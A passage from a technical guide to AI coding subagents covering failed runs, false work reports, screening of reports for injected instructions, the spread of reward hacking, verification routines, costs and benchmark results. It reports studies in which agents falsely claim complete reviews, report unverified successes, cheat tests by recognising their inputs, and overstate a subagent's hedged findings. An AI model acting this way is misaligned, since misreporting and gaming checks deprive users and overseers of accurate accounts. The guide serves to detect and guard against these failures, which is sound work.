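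| Where it ran | What the main agent receives |
|---|---|
| Background, the normal case | A notice that the subagent failed, with the error and the subagent's last output |
| Foreground, after writing some text | That text, with a note that the subagent did not finish |
| Foreground, after only tool calls | An error message and no findings |

When an error stops a subagent, its last output may not be a conclusion. In the login example, a subagent that stopped after twenty files might have just written that the database connection looked suspicious, when it was about to abandon that wrong lead. A main agent that treats this output as the answer will start repairing the wrong code. Once the error has cleared, the main agent should usually resume the subagent instead of starting another.

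Users can also configure backup models for such errors. The subagent then continues with the first backup that accepts the request, and its report opens with a line about the switch. A reader should look for that line before relying on a difficult judgement, since the backup may be weaker.

### Reports of work that nobody did

An unfinished review is more dangerous when it looks finished. Smyth and colleagues measured how often unfinished reviews look finished, using five tasks that included a security audit of 100 files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. They asked twelve models to review everything and state the scope of their review, then compared each final answer with the transcript. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents.

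In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. All the material fitted in the models' context windows, so lack of space doesn't explain the unopened files.

The second experiment compared required subagents with forbidden ones, using six Claude and GPT models and 600 runs for each condition:

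| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents made the reviews better. They also reduced the share of runs with misleading answers from 46% to 30.5%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the final answer was less likely to mention it. For Claude Fable 5, all 22 incomplete reviews with subagents were misleading, compared with 65% of those without. This may be because the main agent sees only the reports and has no record of which files a subagent skipped, though the experiment didn't test this.

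Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while runs that opened every file missed 32.4%. Even when the evidence for a defect had entered the context in full, the agents failed to report it 17% of the time. In one test, models that approved a faulty proof had restated the wrong step in its correct form and then reported checking every line. Smyth and colleagues designed these reviews to be demanding, so the rates would probably be lower for a short search.

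Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports of everyday work from the SWE-chat sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged. A casual check could miss this kind of error because every step the agent described had happened.

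Both studies examined what agents tell users, and Yang and colleagues leave how subagents' reports affect main agents to future work. There is little reason to expect subagents to report more carefully, since they are the same models. A main agent is less likely than a user to notice that a pull request hasn't changed.

### Reports that contain instructions

A subagent may read web pages, files and command output that the user has never seen, and some of that text may be addressed to the main agent. Before delivering a report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the harness's own notices or the start of a new conversation turn, and for mentions of settings that switch off permission checks. It inserts a backslash into any imitations so that they read as ordinary text. If the report imitates a notice or mentions those settings, Claude Code also adds a warning line at the top, but it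 doesn't delete or reword anything.

According to Anthropic's documentation, this scan does not judge whether content is malicious. Suppose a subagent reads a forum post that recommends installing a harmful package to fix the login bug, and repeats the advice in its report. The scan should leave the advice unmarked because it doesn't imitate anything. But an honest security reviewer who finds that a script skips permission checks may trigger the warning by naming the setting that skips them.

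If the main agent follows the advice, the installation still has to pass the session's permission checks and sandbox. In auto mode, a classifier also reviews the subagent's work and its report before delivery. Anthropic warns that this review is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can access. For example, a subagent that reads unfamiliar websites doesn't need access to passwords or a shell.

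### Whether cheating spreads

A report that the tests passed can also be true when the code is useless. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. For example, it could write code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

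When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file with their teammates' code and a label for each submission. When the file contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

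The shared file makes this setting different from ordinary delegation, where a subagent that starts with only a brief can't see what other subagents submitted or whether anyone accepted it. In Vaid's closest test to ordinary delegation, one agent wrote notes and a fresh agent worked on a new problem with only those notes. Of the fresh agents, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't, a difference that could be chance. When the same agent continued to the second problem in one conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%.

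The risk is therefore higher for forks and resumed subagents, which keep the earlier conversation, and for subagents that read each other's code in a shared folder. A main agent can also create the same risk by pasting an earlier subagent's solution into a brief as an example to follow.

One of Vaid's results does apply to a subagent with only a brief. Lone agents that read one extra sentence, stating that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Many briefs define success this way. The agents had already been told not to cheat, so a ban isn't enough to offset the sentence's effect, and the main agent should withhold at least one test from the subagent.

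### What the main agent does with a report

In MS-Eval, a single agent solved 124 tasks on which the same model failed when it could delegate. Over half of these failures came from errors that passed unchecked from one agent to the next. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated an analysis of teaching assistants' workloads to a subagent, which took a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary detail. Other subagents then used this summary to write a spreadsheet and emails without checking it against the data. The run failed after 41 steps, while a single agent had solved the task in 21.

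Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in its description of Opus 5, writing that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

A main agent can also misstate a sound report. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a subagent investigated why an audio player was silent and suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. The main agent dropped the "might" and told the user that this component carried no audio data and caused the silence. Nobody had tested the component separately, and the user had no way to see that the subagent had been unsure.

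At other times the main agent does too little with what it receives. Ding and colleagues found runs in which the subagents completed the main work but the main agent never combined the results. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes agents that notice a contradiction and ignore it. A user can catch both failures by asking the main agent to list each subagent's findings, any disagreements between them, and how it resolved each one.

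### A checking routine

A main agent can use the following routine to check a subagent's report, and a user can use it to check the final answer. It starts with the check that takes the least effort.

1. **Ask for evidence with locations.** Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, compared ordinary requests to Claude Code subagents with structured ones that asked for evidence. The share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, the share that listed the commands run from 7% to 70%, and the share that stated limitations from 0% to 80%. The structured requests used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. They didn't improve the code, because every run had already passed its hidden tests, but they gave the reader something to check. It is better to ask for a command's output than for a verdict on it. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported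 "All clean" after reducing a code checker's output to a line that proved only that the checker had run.

2. **Open the facts a decision rests on.** In the login example, the subagent reported that no other code uses the setting. If the main agent is about to change that setting's unit, this is the sentence to check, and a search for the setting's name takes seconds. Random spot checks are much weaker. If a report has 40 entries and four are wrong, opening five at random finds at least one error with a probability of only

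$$1 - \frac{\binom{36}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} \approx 0.43$$

The way to check a report of code changes is to read the list of changed lines. The developer of *Jas* found that subagents' summaries "describe intent, not effect".

3. **Run the tests again.** The main agent should do this itself, on the version it is about to accept. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its new version as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old one. The list of changed files also shows whether the subagent edited the tests. Repeating the same tests won't expose code written to recognise their inputs, so at least one input should be new.

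4. **Read the transcript when the stakes justify it.** A security review or a deletion of data usually qualifies, and a search for a function's name usually doesn't. The transcript can settle whether the subagent did what it reported. For a review of 100 files, the reader can search the transcript for each file's contents. A file name alone proves little, because it also appears in a directory listing. In Claude Code, the transcripts are in a `subagents` folder under the session's folder in `~/.claude/projects/`. A team that may need them after the default 30 days should copy them.

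A model can do part of the last step. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports and the transcripts behind them. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of false claim they had identified, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. One step in the procedure is to check whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report. A fresh subagent can follow the same procedure if it gets both the transcript and the report.

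## What subagents cost

Model providers charge for every request, and an agent sends one request per step. Park and colleagues write the price of a request as

$$C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O$$

*R* is the number of cached tokens the model reads, *W* the number of new input tokens the provider processes and caches, *U* the number of new input tokens it doesn't cache, and *O* the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the price of one token of the corresponding kind. The list-price cost of a run is the sum of *C* over every request by the main agent and its subagents.

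Cached tokens are the cheapest kind, but they made up as much as 73% of the cost in the logs of real sessions that Park and colleagues analysed, because the agent rereads its whole context at every step. For Claude Opus 5.5, cached tokens cost a twentieth as much as new input, while output costs five times as much as new input. Storing input in the cache adds 25% to its price.

### The same search in two places

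Suppose new input costs $4 per million tokens, cached input $0.40 and output $20, with no extra charge for storing. The main conversation has 150,000 tokens, and the main agent needs a search that takes 20 steps. Each step adds 4,000 tokens of results and 300 tokens of output. The main agent can do the search itself or give it to a subagent that starts with 10,000 tokens:

| | Main agent | Subagent |
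|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 3.76 million tokens, $1.50 | 0.95 million tokens, $0.38 |
| New input | 80,000 tokens, $0.32 | 90,000 tokens, $0.36 |
| Output | 6,000 tokens, $0.12 | 6,000 tokens, $0.12 |
| Two extra steps by the main agent | None | 300,000 cached tokens, $0.12 |
| Total | $1.94 | $0.98 |

The main agent uses the two extra steps to write the brief and read the report. The table leaves out both texts and each agent's re-reading of its own output, which together would add two or three cents to either column. The subagent costs half as much because it carries 10,000 tokens through the search instead of 150,000.

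Delegation also makes the later steps cheaper. If the main agent does the search, 80,000 tokens of results stay in its conversation and add about 3 cents to every step that follows, or $0.96 over thirty steps. A fork saves money only on these later steps. Its search would cost about $2.06, including the two extra steps, because it carries the whole conversation, as the main agent does.

The saving depends on how many tokens the main conversation already holds. In the engineer's longer sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the average step read 70,000 cached tokens in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last. Delegating the example search would save $0.39 at 70,000 tokens, $2.56 at 372,000, and nothing below about 16,000.

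The cost of a search grows faster than its number of steps, because the subagent re-reads all the earlier results at each step. If the subagent needed 40 steps instead of 20, its own cost would rise from $0.86 to $2.32. Splitting the 40 steps evenly between two subagents would cost $1.72 in total, as long as neither needed the other's results.

The price of cached tokens matters too. Without the regional surcharge that Park and colleagues paid, Opus 5.5 costs the same as in the example for new input and output, but only $0.20 per million cached tokens. At that price, the search costs $1.19 in the main conversation and $0.73 in a subagent. Very long conversations can cost more than the formula suggests. The GPT models on the same price list cost twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens.

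### Why runs with subagents usually cost more

The example assumes the same work is done with and without a subagent, but adding subagents usually changes how much work the agents do. That is why a subagent can halve the price of a search, while Anthropic's research system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

Delegating a search can cost more than leaving it to the main agent, partly because the subagent may have to reread what the main agent already holds. If the subagent must first read 60,000 such tokens and opens them all in one step, reading them costs $0.24 and keeping them in context for the other 19 steps costs $0.46, or about $0.70 in total. If it instead needs 15 extra steps of 4,000 tokens each, the delegated search costs $2.02, more than the main agent would have spent.

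Subagents can also repeat each other's reading. When Park and colleagues had agents answer questions from a large set of documents, 42% of the directory listings repeated one that another session with the same model and harness had already made. These were separate sessions, not subagents, but a fresh subagent knows just as little about the folders when it starts.

The starting context may also be larger than 10,000 tokens. One subagent in the engineer's logs read 24,643 cached tokens at its second step, most of which were probably instructions and tool definitions. Starting the example search with 25,000 tokens would add $0.17.

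Checking a subagent's report adds steps to the main conversation, where steps are most expensive. Opening four files to verify the findings would cost about $0.34, a third of the price of the whole delegated search. Coordination also adds steps. Gu and Lin report that when GPT-6.1-Sol ran in Claude Code with its usual subagents, it made 23 calls per task just to keep a task list and message its subagents.

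Subagents also tend to do more work than a single agent would. In Xia and colleagues' search experiment, tool calls per question more than doubled when the agent could delegate. The extra work can be worth paying for. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents that had to use subagents read more of the material and reported more of the planted defects. Even when subagents make a search cheaper, the whole task may not be cheaper. The section "Measured effect on finished software" gives the cost multiples from controlled comparisons.

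Agent teams, whose members are full sessions, use even more tokens. In August, Anthropic estimated that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its members work in plan mode.

### Counting every token

Vartziotis and colleagues counted almost a billion tokens in the engineer's main conversations over ten weeks. Cached reads made up 94.8%, newly stored input 4.9% and output 0.4%. At the example's prices, cached reads would account for about 59% of the cost, so a user who looked only at new input and output would miss more than half of it.

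The subagents' tokens are even easier to miss, because when a subagent finishes, the main conversation's log records only the tokens of its last model call. In one delegation, the subagent's eight calls read 284,186 cached tokens in total, but the main log recorded only the 54,079 read by the last call.

Over 106 delegations, the main logs recorded 6.0 million tokens and the subagents' own transcripts recorded 59.8 million, ten times as many. The gap grows with the number of calls, so it was widest for Explore subagents (11.5 times) and narrowest for general-purpose ones (6.8 times). In 77% of cases, the main log also omitted the subagent's model, so nobody could have calculated the cost of the run from that log. What the logs record may change between versions of Claude Code.

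Even after the correction, subagents made 28% of the model calls but used only about 6.4% of all recorded tokens. In real use, as in the worked example, the average call processed fewer tokens in these subagents (about 45,000) than in the main conversation (about 267,000).

To get the right total, a user has to combine the main transcript with all the subagent transcripts and avoid two kinds of double counting. Claude Code writes a separate record for each piece of a response, such as a paragraph or a tool call, and every record repeats the token counts of the whole response. Counting these repeats would alone have doubled the total in the engineer's logs. When a user resumes a session, Claude Code also copies the earlier records into the new file, and counting those copies would have added another 28%.

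The ID of each response solves both problems, because all copies share it. This Python script counts each ID once and adds up the tokens by model:

```python
import json
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

# Replace PROJECT and SESSION with the names of the folders.
session = Path("~/.claude/projects/PROJECT/SESSION").expanduser()
files = [session.with_suffix(".jsonl"), *session.glob("subagents/*.jsonl")]

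responses = {}
for file in files:
    for line in file.open(encoding="utf-8"):
        record = json.loads(line)
        if record.get("type") == "assistant":
            message = record["message"]
            responses[message["id"]] = message   # copies overwrite each other

totals = Counter()
for message in responses.values():
    for kind in ("cache_read_input_tokens", "cache_creation_input_tokens",
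                 "input_tokens", "output_tokens"):
        totals[message["model"], kind] += message["usage"].get(kind) or 0
print(totals)
```

Multiplying each total by the model's price gives the list-price cost. Adding the token figures in the main agent's tool results would count the calls they cover twice, because the transcripts already include those calls.

Developers who run Claude Code from their own program through Anthropic's Agent SDK don't need the script. According to Anthropic, the `usage` field in the final result covers only the main agent, but `modelUsage` and `total_cost_usd` include every subagent. The output token counts on individual messages are placeholders, so those counts should come from the final result. The dollar total is an estimate based on a price list built into the software. For a resumed session it includes what the session spent earlier, so adding up the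 results of several resumed runs would count some of the spending twice.

### Running subagents on cheaper models

A cheaper model lowers the price of every token a subagent uses. Gu and Lin tested an extreme case with Delegent, using GPT-6.1-Sol as the main agent. The subagents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one workstation graphics card, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM none. As subagents, they did much better:

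| Benchmark | Solved without a small model | Solved with Qwen | Solved with MiniCPM | Cost with Qwen run locally | Cost with Qwen at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 46 | 46 | 47 | 44% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 | 63 | 62 | 37% | 43% |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 | 29 | 30 | 33% | 38% |

The percentages are relative to the cost of running everything on GPT-6.1-Sol, and the figures for local use exclude hardware and electricity. On DeepSWE, spending on GPT-6.1-Sol fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and paying an outside provider to run Qwen added $0.10.

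In the baseline runs, which did not include the small models, GPT-6.1-Sol still used Claude Code's ordinary subagents in 98% of DeepSWE tasks. Those subagents also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol and accounted for 53% of the cost. The results therefore show that subagents cost less when they run on small models, but not that using subagents costs less than using none.

Much of the saving came from the instruction that Gu and Lin gave the main agent. Besides the rules on code changes and short reports described earlier, it bans task lists and tells the main agent to start independent subagents together. The results on the 50 DeepSWE tasks were:

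| Subagents' model | Without the instruction: solved | Cost | With the instruction: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

The instruction cut the cost by 40% without any change of model. It also seems to have prevented a drop in solved tasks with the weakest subagents, which solved only 22 without it. With only 50 tasks, a difference of a few could be chance, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

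The savings also depended on how much work there was to hand off. On coding tasks where GPT-6.1-Sol needed fewer than 25 calls on its own, using a small model typically cut the cost to about 60% of the original, but 11% of these tasks became more expensive. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. Claude Opus 5.5 takes far fewer steps per DeepSWE task than GPT-6.1-Sol, and its cost fell only to 69%.

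The pattern was the same for search. GPT-6.1-Sol answered 663 of 694 questions correctly both with and without Qwen, but with Qwen its cost fell to 41% of what it was without. The cost fell to between 25% and 31% where GPT-6.1-Sol had to open whole documents, but only to 63% where it could use a command that returned just the matching lines. These figures leave out the cost of running Qwen.

A cheap subagent can fail fairly often and still save money. In the earlier example, using a model at a tenth of the price would cut the cost of the delegated search from $0.98 to about $0.21. If the subagent's report is useless, the main agent has to do the search itself, which costs another $1.94. The cheap subagent still costs less on average than an expensive one that never fails, as long as fewer than about four in ten searches fail and the main agent detects every failure. A false report that the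 main agent accepts could cost far more. Weaker subagents also saved nothing in some of the coding comparisons in "Measured effect on finished software".

### Lower costs with a single agent

Park and colleagues looked for savings in the harness and first estimated how much an agent could save if each subtask had only the context it needed. This saving is the main economic argument for subagents. When they recalculated the cost of finished benchmark runs this way, it fell by 2% in runs with fewer than 25,000 tokens of context and by 30% in runs with more than 100,000. These are upper limits, because nobody can predict so precisely during a run which earlier steps will matter.

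One alternative to subagents is to keep a single agent and replace the history of its older steps with a short summary. Its developers chose not to use subagents because a user or a model would have to write the list of subtasks, which adds cost. In coding tasks with the small model GPT-6 Luna, summarizing reduced cached reads by 25% but total cost by only about 6%. The agent made 9% more tool calls, partly to recover lost information, and the provider had to process the rewritten conversation again. A subagent avoids this reprocessing because its search results never enter the main conversation.

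The full system added four more techniques:

- shortening tool results before the model reads them
- removing old lines that the agent is unlikely to need again
- giving the agent a searchable index of the files
- asking the agent to make several tool calls in one step

Together, the five techniques reduced the average cost to 77% of the original, while accuracy fell to 97% of its original level. In Claude Code, the cost fell to 81%. The savings were smaller on coding benchmarks, where costs were 80% to 96% of the original, and 17% to 29% of all tasks became more expensive. As with Delegent, costs fell most on long runs. Runs of more than a million tokens cost 67% of the original, compared with 93% for runs of fewer than 100,000.

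Users can get some of this benefit without new software by starting a new session for each unrelated task. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that the engineer could have avoided up to 76% of the cached reads this way. The actual reduction would be smaller, since some tasks would have needed information from earlier in the session.

### Waiting time

Subagents that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, as Anthropic points out. Three searches that take two, three and ten minutes finish in ten minutes instead of fifteen, not counting the time for the briefs and reports.

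A single slow subagent can cancel out the benefit. In the engineer's logs, 6 of 106 subagent runs lasted more than an hour. If each of five subagents had that chance of a long run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would take more than an hour would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{100}{106}\right)^5 \approx 0.25$$

Some of those hours may have been spent waiting for the user, so the real risk is probably lower when someone is watching. This is another reason to put a stopping rule in every brief.

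Cheaper subagents may also be slower. With Qwen on local hardware, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short SWE-bench Verified tasks took about twice as long. The delay may not matter for overnight work, but it would for someone waiting for the result.

A long wait can also raise the cost. When a developer pays per token, Claude Code's cached tokens expire after five minutes by default. If a subagent takes longer and the main agent sends no requests in the meantime, the next step in the example has to process all 150,000 tokens again, for $0.60 instead of $0.06. The engineer's Plan subagents took a median of almost ten minutes, so they would often have exceeded this limit. For subscribers, the cache lasts one hour in their own conversations until they exceed their plan's included usage.

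### Usage limits

Subscribers usually have a usage allowance instead of being billed for each use. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, one allowance covers Claude Code (including subagents), Claude chat and Cowork, with a five-hour limit and a weekly one. Once a user reaches either limit, switching to a cheaper model doesn't restore access, because all models share the allowance. Opus also has a separate limit, and a user who reaches only that one can continue with another model.

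Parallel subagents can use up a usage window quickly. Twenty subagents like the one in the example would cost about $17 in a few minutes, while Anthropic's business customers spent an average of about $13 per developer per active day in August. The `/usage` command in Claude Code shows what share of a subscriber's recent usage came from subagents, but only for sessions on the same computer.

### Caps on number, depth and spending

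Most harnesses limit both the number of subagents and how deeply they can nest. Claude Code defaults to 20 subagents at once and three layers. In May, OpenAI set Codex's defaults at six open threads and one layer, and warned that deeper nesting increases token use, waiting time and the load on the user's machine. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, allows five layers and five active subagents per agent.

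Limits per agent multiply with each layer. If every agent starts *b* subagents and there are *d* layers, the total is

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

If each agent launches five subagents, five layers add up to 3,905 subagents. Few real tasks would come near this number, and OpenClaw has other limits that may prevent it. Reducing the depth to two layers lowers the total to 30.

Neither kind of cap limits the total cost, because a finished subagent makes room for another. Developers who use the Agent SDK can limit it by setting `maxBudgetUsd`, which applies to the combined spending of the main agent and all its subagents. A $5 cap would cover about five of the delegated searches in the example. Claude Code stops only once its cost estimate reaches the cap, so the final amount can be slightly higher.

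Anthropic recommends these limits particularly for Claude Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models. A developer who replaces Claude Code's standard system prompt also removes its instruction to Opus 5 not to start subagents unless asked, and may not notice the extra cost until the bill arrives.

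## Measured effect on finished software

To show whether subagents improve a program, an experiment has to run the same model on the same task with and without subagents. The scoring tests must stay hidden from the agent so that it can't write code just to pass them. Two runs of the same set-up rarely get the same score, so the experiment also needs repeated runs, many tasks or both.

The final scores alone don't settle the matter, since one run may have taken longer or cost more. A better method is to save the code every few minutes and score each saved copy. If *S*(*c*) is the score of the last copy saved before a run has spent *c* dollars, the gain at equal cost is

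$$\Delta(c) = S_{\text{subagents}}(c) - S_{\text{single}}(c)$$

The gain at equal time is measured the same way, using minutes instead of dollars. A run keeps its final score after it ends.

### Sixty random tasks in Codex

Lyu, Yin and Zhang used this method in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (November 2026). They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten at each level of difficulty. In NL2Repo, the agent gets a written specification of a Python library and must write the whole library. In ProgramBench, it gets a program's documentation and a runnable copy of the program, but no source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way.

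Codex did each task with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, and again with one extra sentence that allowed the main agent to delegate as it saw fit. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The main agent delegated every time it was allowed to, typically to between 7 and 10 subagents. Lyu and colleagues then repeated the ProgramBench half with two newer models:

| ProgramBench, 30 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | With subagents | GPT-6 Sol alone | With subagents | GPT-6.1 Sol alone | With subagents |
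|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed after 20 minutes | 69.4% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 64.0% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Tests passed at the end | 76.2% | 77.4% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 79.5% | 84.2% |
| Average time | 39 min | 40 min | 18 min | 24 min | 61 min | 52 min |
| Average cost | $5.69 | $18.32 | $1.77 | $5.52 | $5.50 | $14.30 |
| Tests passed once $3 is spent | 67.6% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 39.9% | 76.0% | 1.0% |

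All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so differences in cost between the models reflect token use. Subagents added 1.2, 1.5 and 4.7 points, at 3.2, 3.1 and 2.6 times the cost. The difference in the last row is so large because runs with subagents had often spent $3 before they had a program that could run.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent was ahead at every budget up to about $23, four times what it spent on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the single agent at budgets above the point where it stopped, because it left the rest of the money unspent. The next section covers runs in which it had to keep going.

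On NL2Repo, subagents raised the final score from 67.7% to 70.6% at 3.8 times the cost, and shortened the average run from 27 minutes to 19. After five minutes, runs with subagents had passed 47.2% of tests, compared with 16.9% for runs without them. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so a module can pass as soon as a subagent has written it. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes with subagents and 9.0 minutes alone.

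### Cheaper subagents that saved nothing

Lyu and colleagues also kept Sol as the main agent and ran the subagents on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose input tokens cost a twentieth as much:

| | NL2Repo: tests passed | Cost | ProgramBench: tests passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 67.7% | $3.02 | 76.2% | $5.69 |
| Sol with Luna subagents | 65.3% | $5.12 | 74.0% | $6.08 |
| Sol with Sol subagents | 70.6% | $11.56 | 77.4% | $18.32 |

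The Luna subagents accounted for only 3% of the total cost on NL2Repo, but the main agent's own cost was 1.6 times that of an agent working without subagents, and the result was slightly worse. This is consistent with Gu and Lin's savings with small models, which were relative to runs with expensive subagents.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, more than the gain from subagents. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their comparison of runs with and without subagents, the gain changed sign on 10 of the 30 tasks. For the networking program quinn, the measured gain with GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.0 point in one comparison and 28.4 points in a repeat. With GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents lowered quinn's score from 96.7% to 68.4%, partly because a module written by one subagent made every connection wait 30 seconds.

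Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise. If scores vary normally, an average difference of 7 points between two runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.2 points for one run. A gain compares two runs, so for 30 tasks the standard error from rerun variation is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 6.2}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

Chance could easily produce a gain of 1.2 or 1.5 points. The 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to attribute to chance, although 2.5 of those points come from a single task, hush, where the score rose from 13.0% to 87.7%. The median task gained 1.5 points. The average gain was positive with all three models and on both benchmarks, so a small real gain is more likely than none. Pooling both repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a gain of 2.2 points at 2.6 times the cost.

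### Hard tasks and a smaller test in Claude Code

Subagents helped more on ProgramBench's hard tasks. With the three models, the median gains were 2.0, 5.6 and 8.4 points on hard tasks, compared with 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 on easy and medium tasks. On NL2Repo, subagents helped less on hard tasks, with a gain of 1.1 points compared with 3.3 on the others.

Lyu and colleagues suspect the difference arises because ProgramBench agents can run the original program to check their work, while NL2Repo agents don't have it. The subagents' behaviour fits this explanation. In the second set of GPT-5.6 Sol runs on ProgramBench, the main agents started 331 subagents. Only two wrote any code for the program, and nearly all the rest investigated how the original behaves. GPT-6.1 Sol started only two to seven subagents per task, and on the 15 tasks examined, almost all the subagents wrote code. The section "Where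 the gain comes from, and when one agent can match it" covers experiments on a larger set of hard tasks.

The smaller test in Claude Code used Opus 5.5 on ten random tasks from each benchmark, with one run per set-up. On ProgramBench, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. The main agent started four or more subagents on only four tasks, and scores on three of those rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points. On the other six tasks it started at most two, and the scores with and without subagents were within two points.

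On NL2Repo, the single agent scored 94.4%, the version with Opus subagents 90.5% and the version with Haiku 4.5 subagents 88.0%. The gap comes from one task, in which both versions with subagents left out helper code that the hidden tests needed. On the other nine tasks, the three averages were almost the same.

### Three products, five benchmarks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*. They ran 354 tasks in Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Kimi Code with Kimi K3. Each assistant did every task once with parallel subagents switched on and once with them off, using the same model, prompt and time limit both times. The 2,124 runs cost almost $21,000.

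Besides NL2Repo and ProgramBench, the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, and two other benchmarks. RepoZero asks for a translation of existing code, from Python to JavaScript or from C to Rust. LoopsBench asks for a long series of changes that build on one another. This table gives the change in the share of tests passed when subagents were available, in percentage points, with the smallest coding jobs first:

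| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| LoopsBench | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

The average gain from subagents rises with the amount of code a task requires. Claude Code's collapse on RepoZero exaggerates the trend, but Codex shows it too, with a larger gain on each benchmark from RepoZero onwards. A repair in SWE-bench Verified usually changes a few lines in one place, so there is little work to divide among subagents. On these issues, using subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex solved 71% with or without them.

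The ProgramBench row provides little evidence about the effect of subagents in Claude Code and Kimi Code, which passed less than 2% of the tests with or without them. Their runs lasted 39 to 40 minutes on average, and the limit was 40 minutes in the example that Li and colleagues describe.

In that example, Kimi Code had to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. The main agent wrote the shared code, and after 17.5 minutes it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents. It divided the work sensibly, but then waited for all the subagents to report because it wrongly assumed they had two hours. Two had reported when time ran out, and the main agent never assembled or tested the program. The result passed 92 of 440 tests.

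Differences in how the products delegate may explain some of the gaps between them. Codex had an average peak of at most three subagents at once in any group of tasks. Claude Code started an average of 134 subagents per hard LoopsBench task. Li and colleagues read all 1,062 transcripts of runs with subagents enabled and found coordination failures in 650. In 40% of Claude Code's failures, side tasks used up the time needed for essential work. In 63% of Codex's failures, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordination.

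Each product also ran on a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Claude Code was tested in its ultracode setting, in which it writes a script to direct many subagents, so its results may not apply to ordinary delegation. Li and colleagues ran each combination once. Over all tasks, the fall in tasks solved was statistically significant for Claude Code and Kimi Code, but the small rise for Codex was not.

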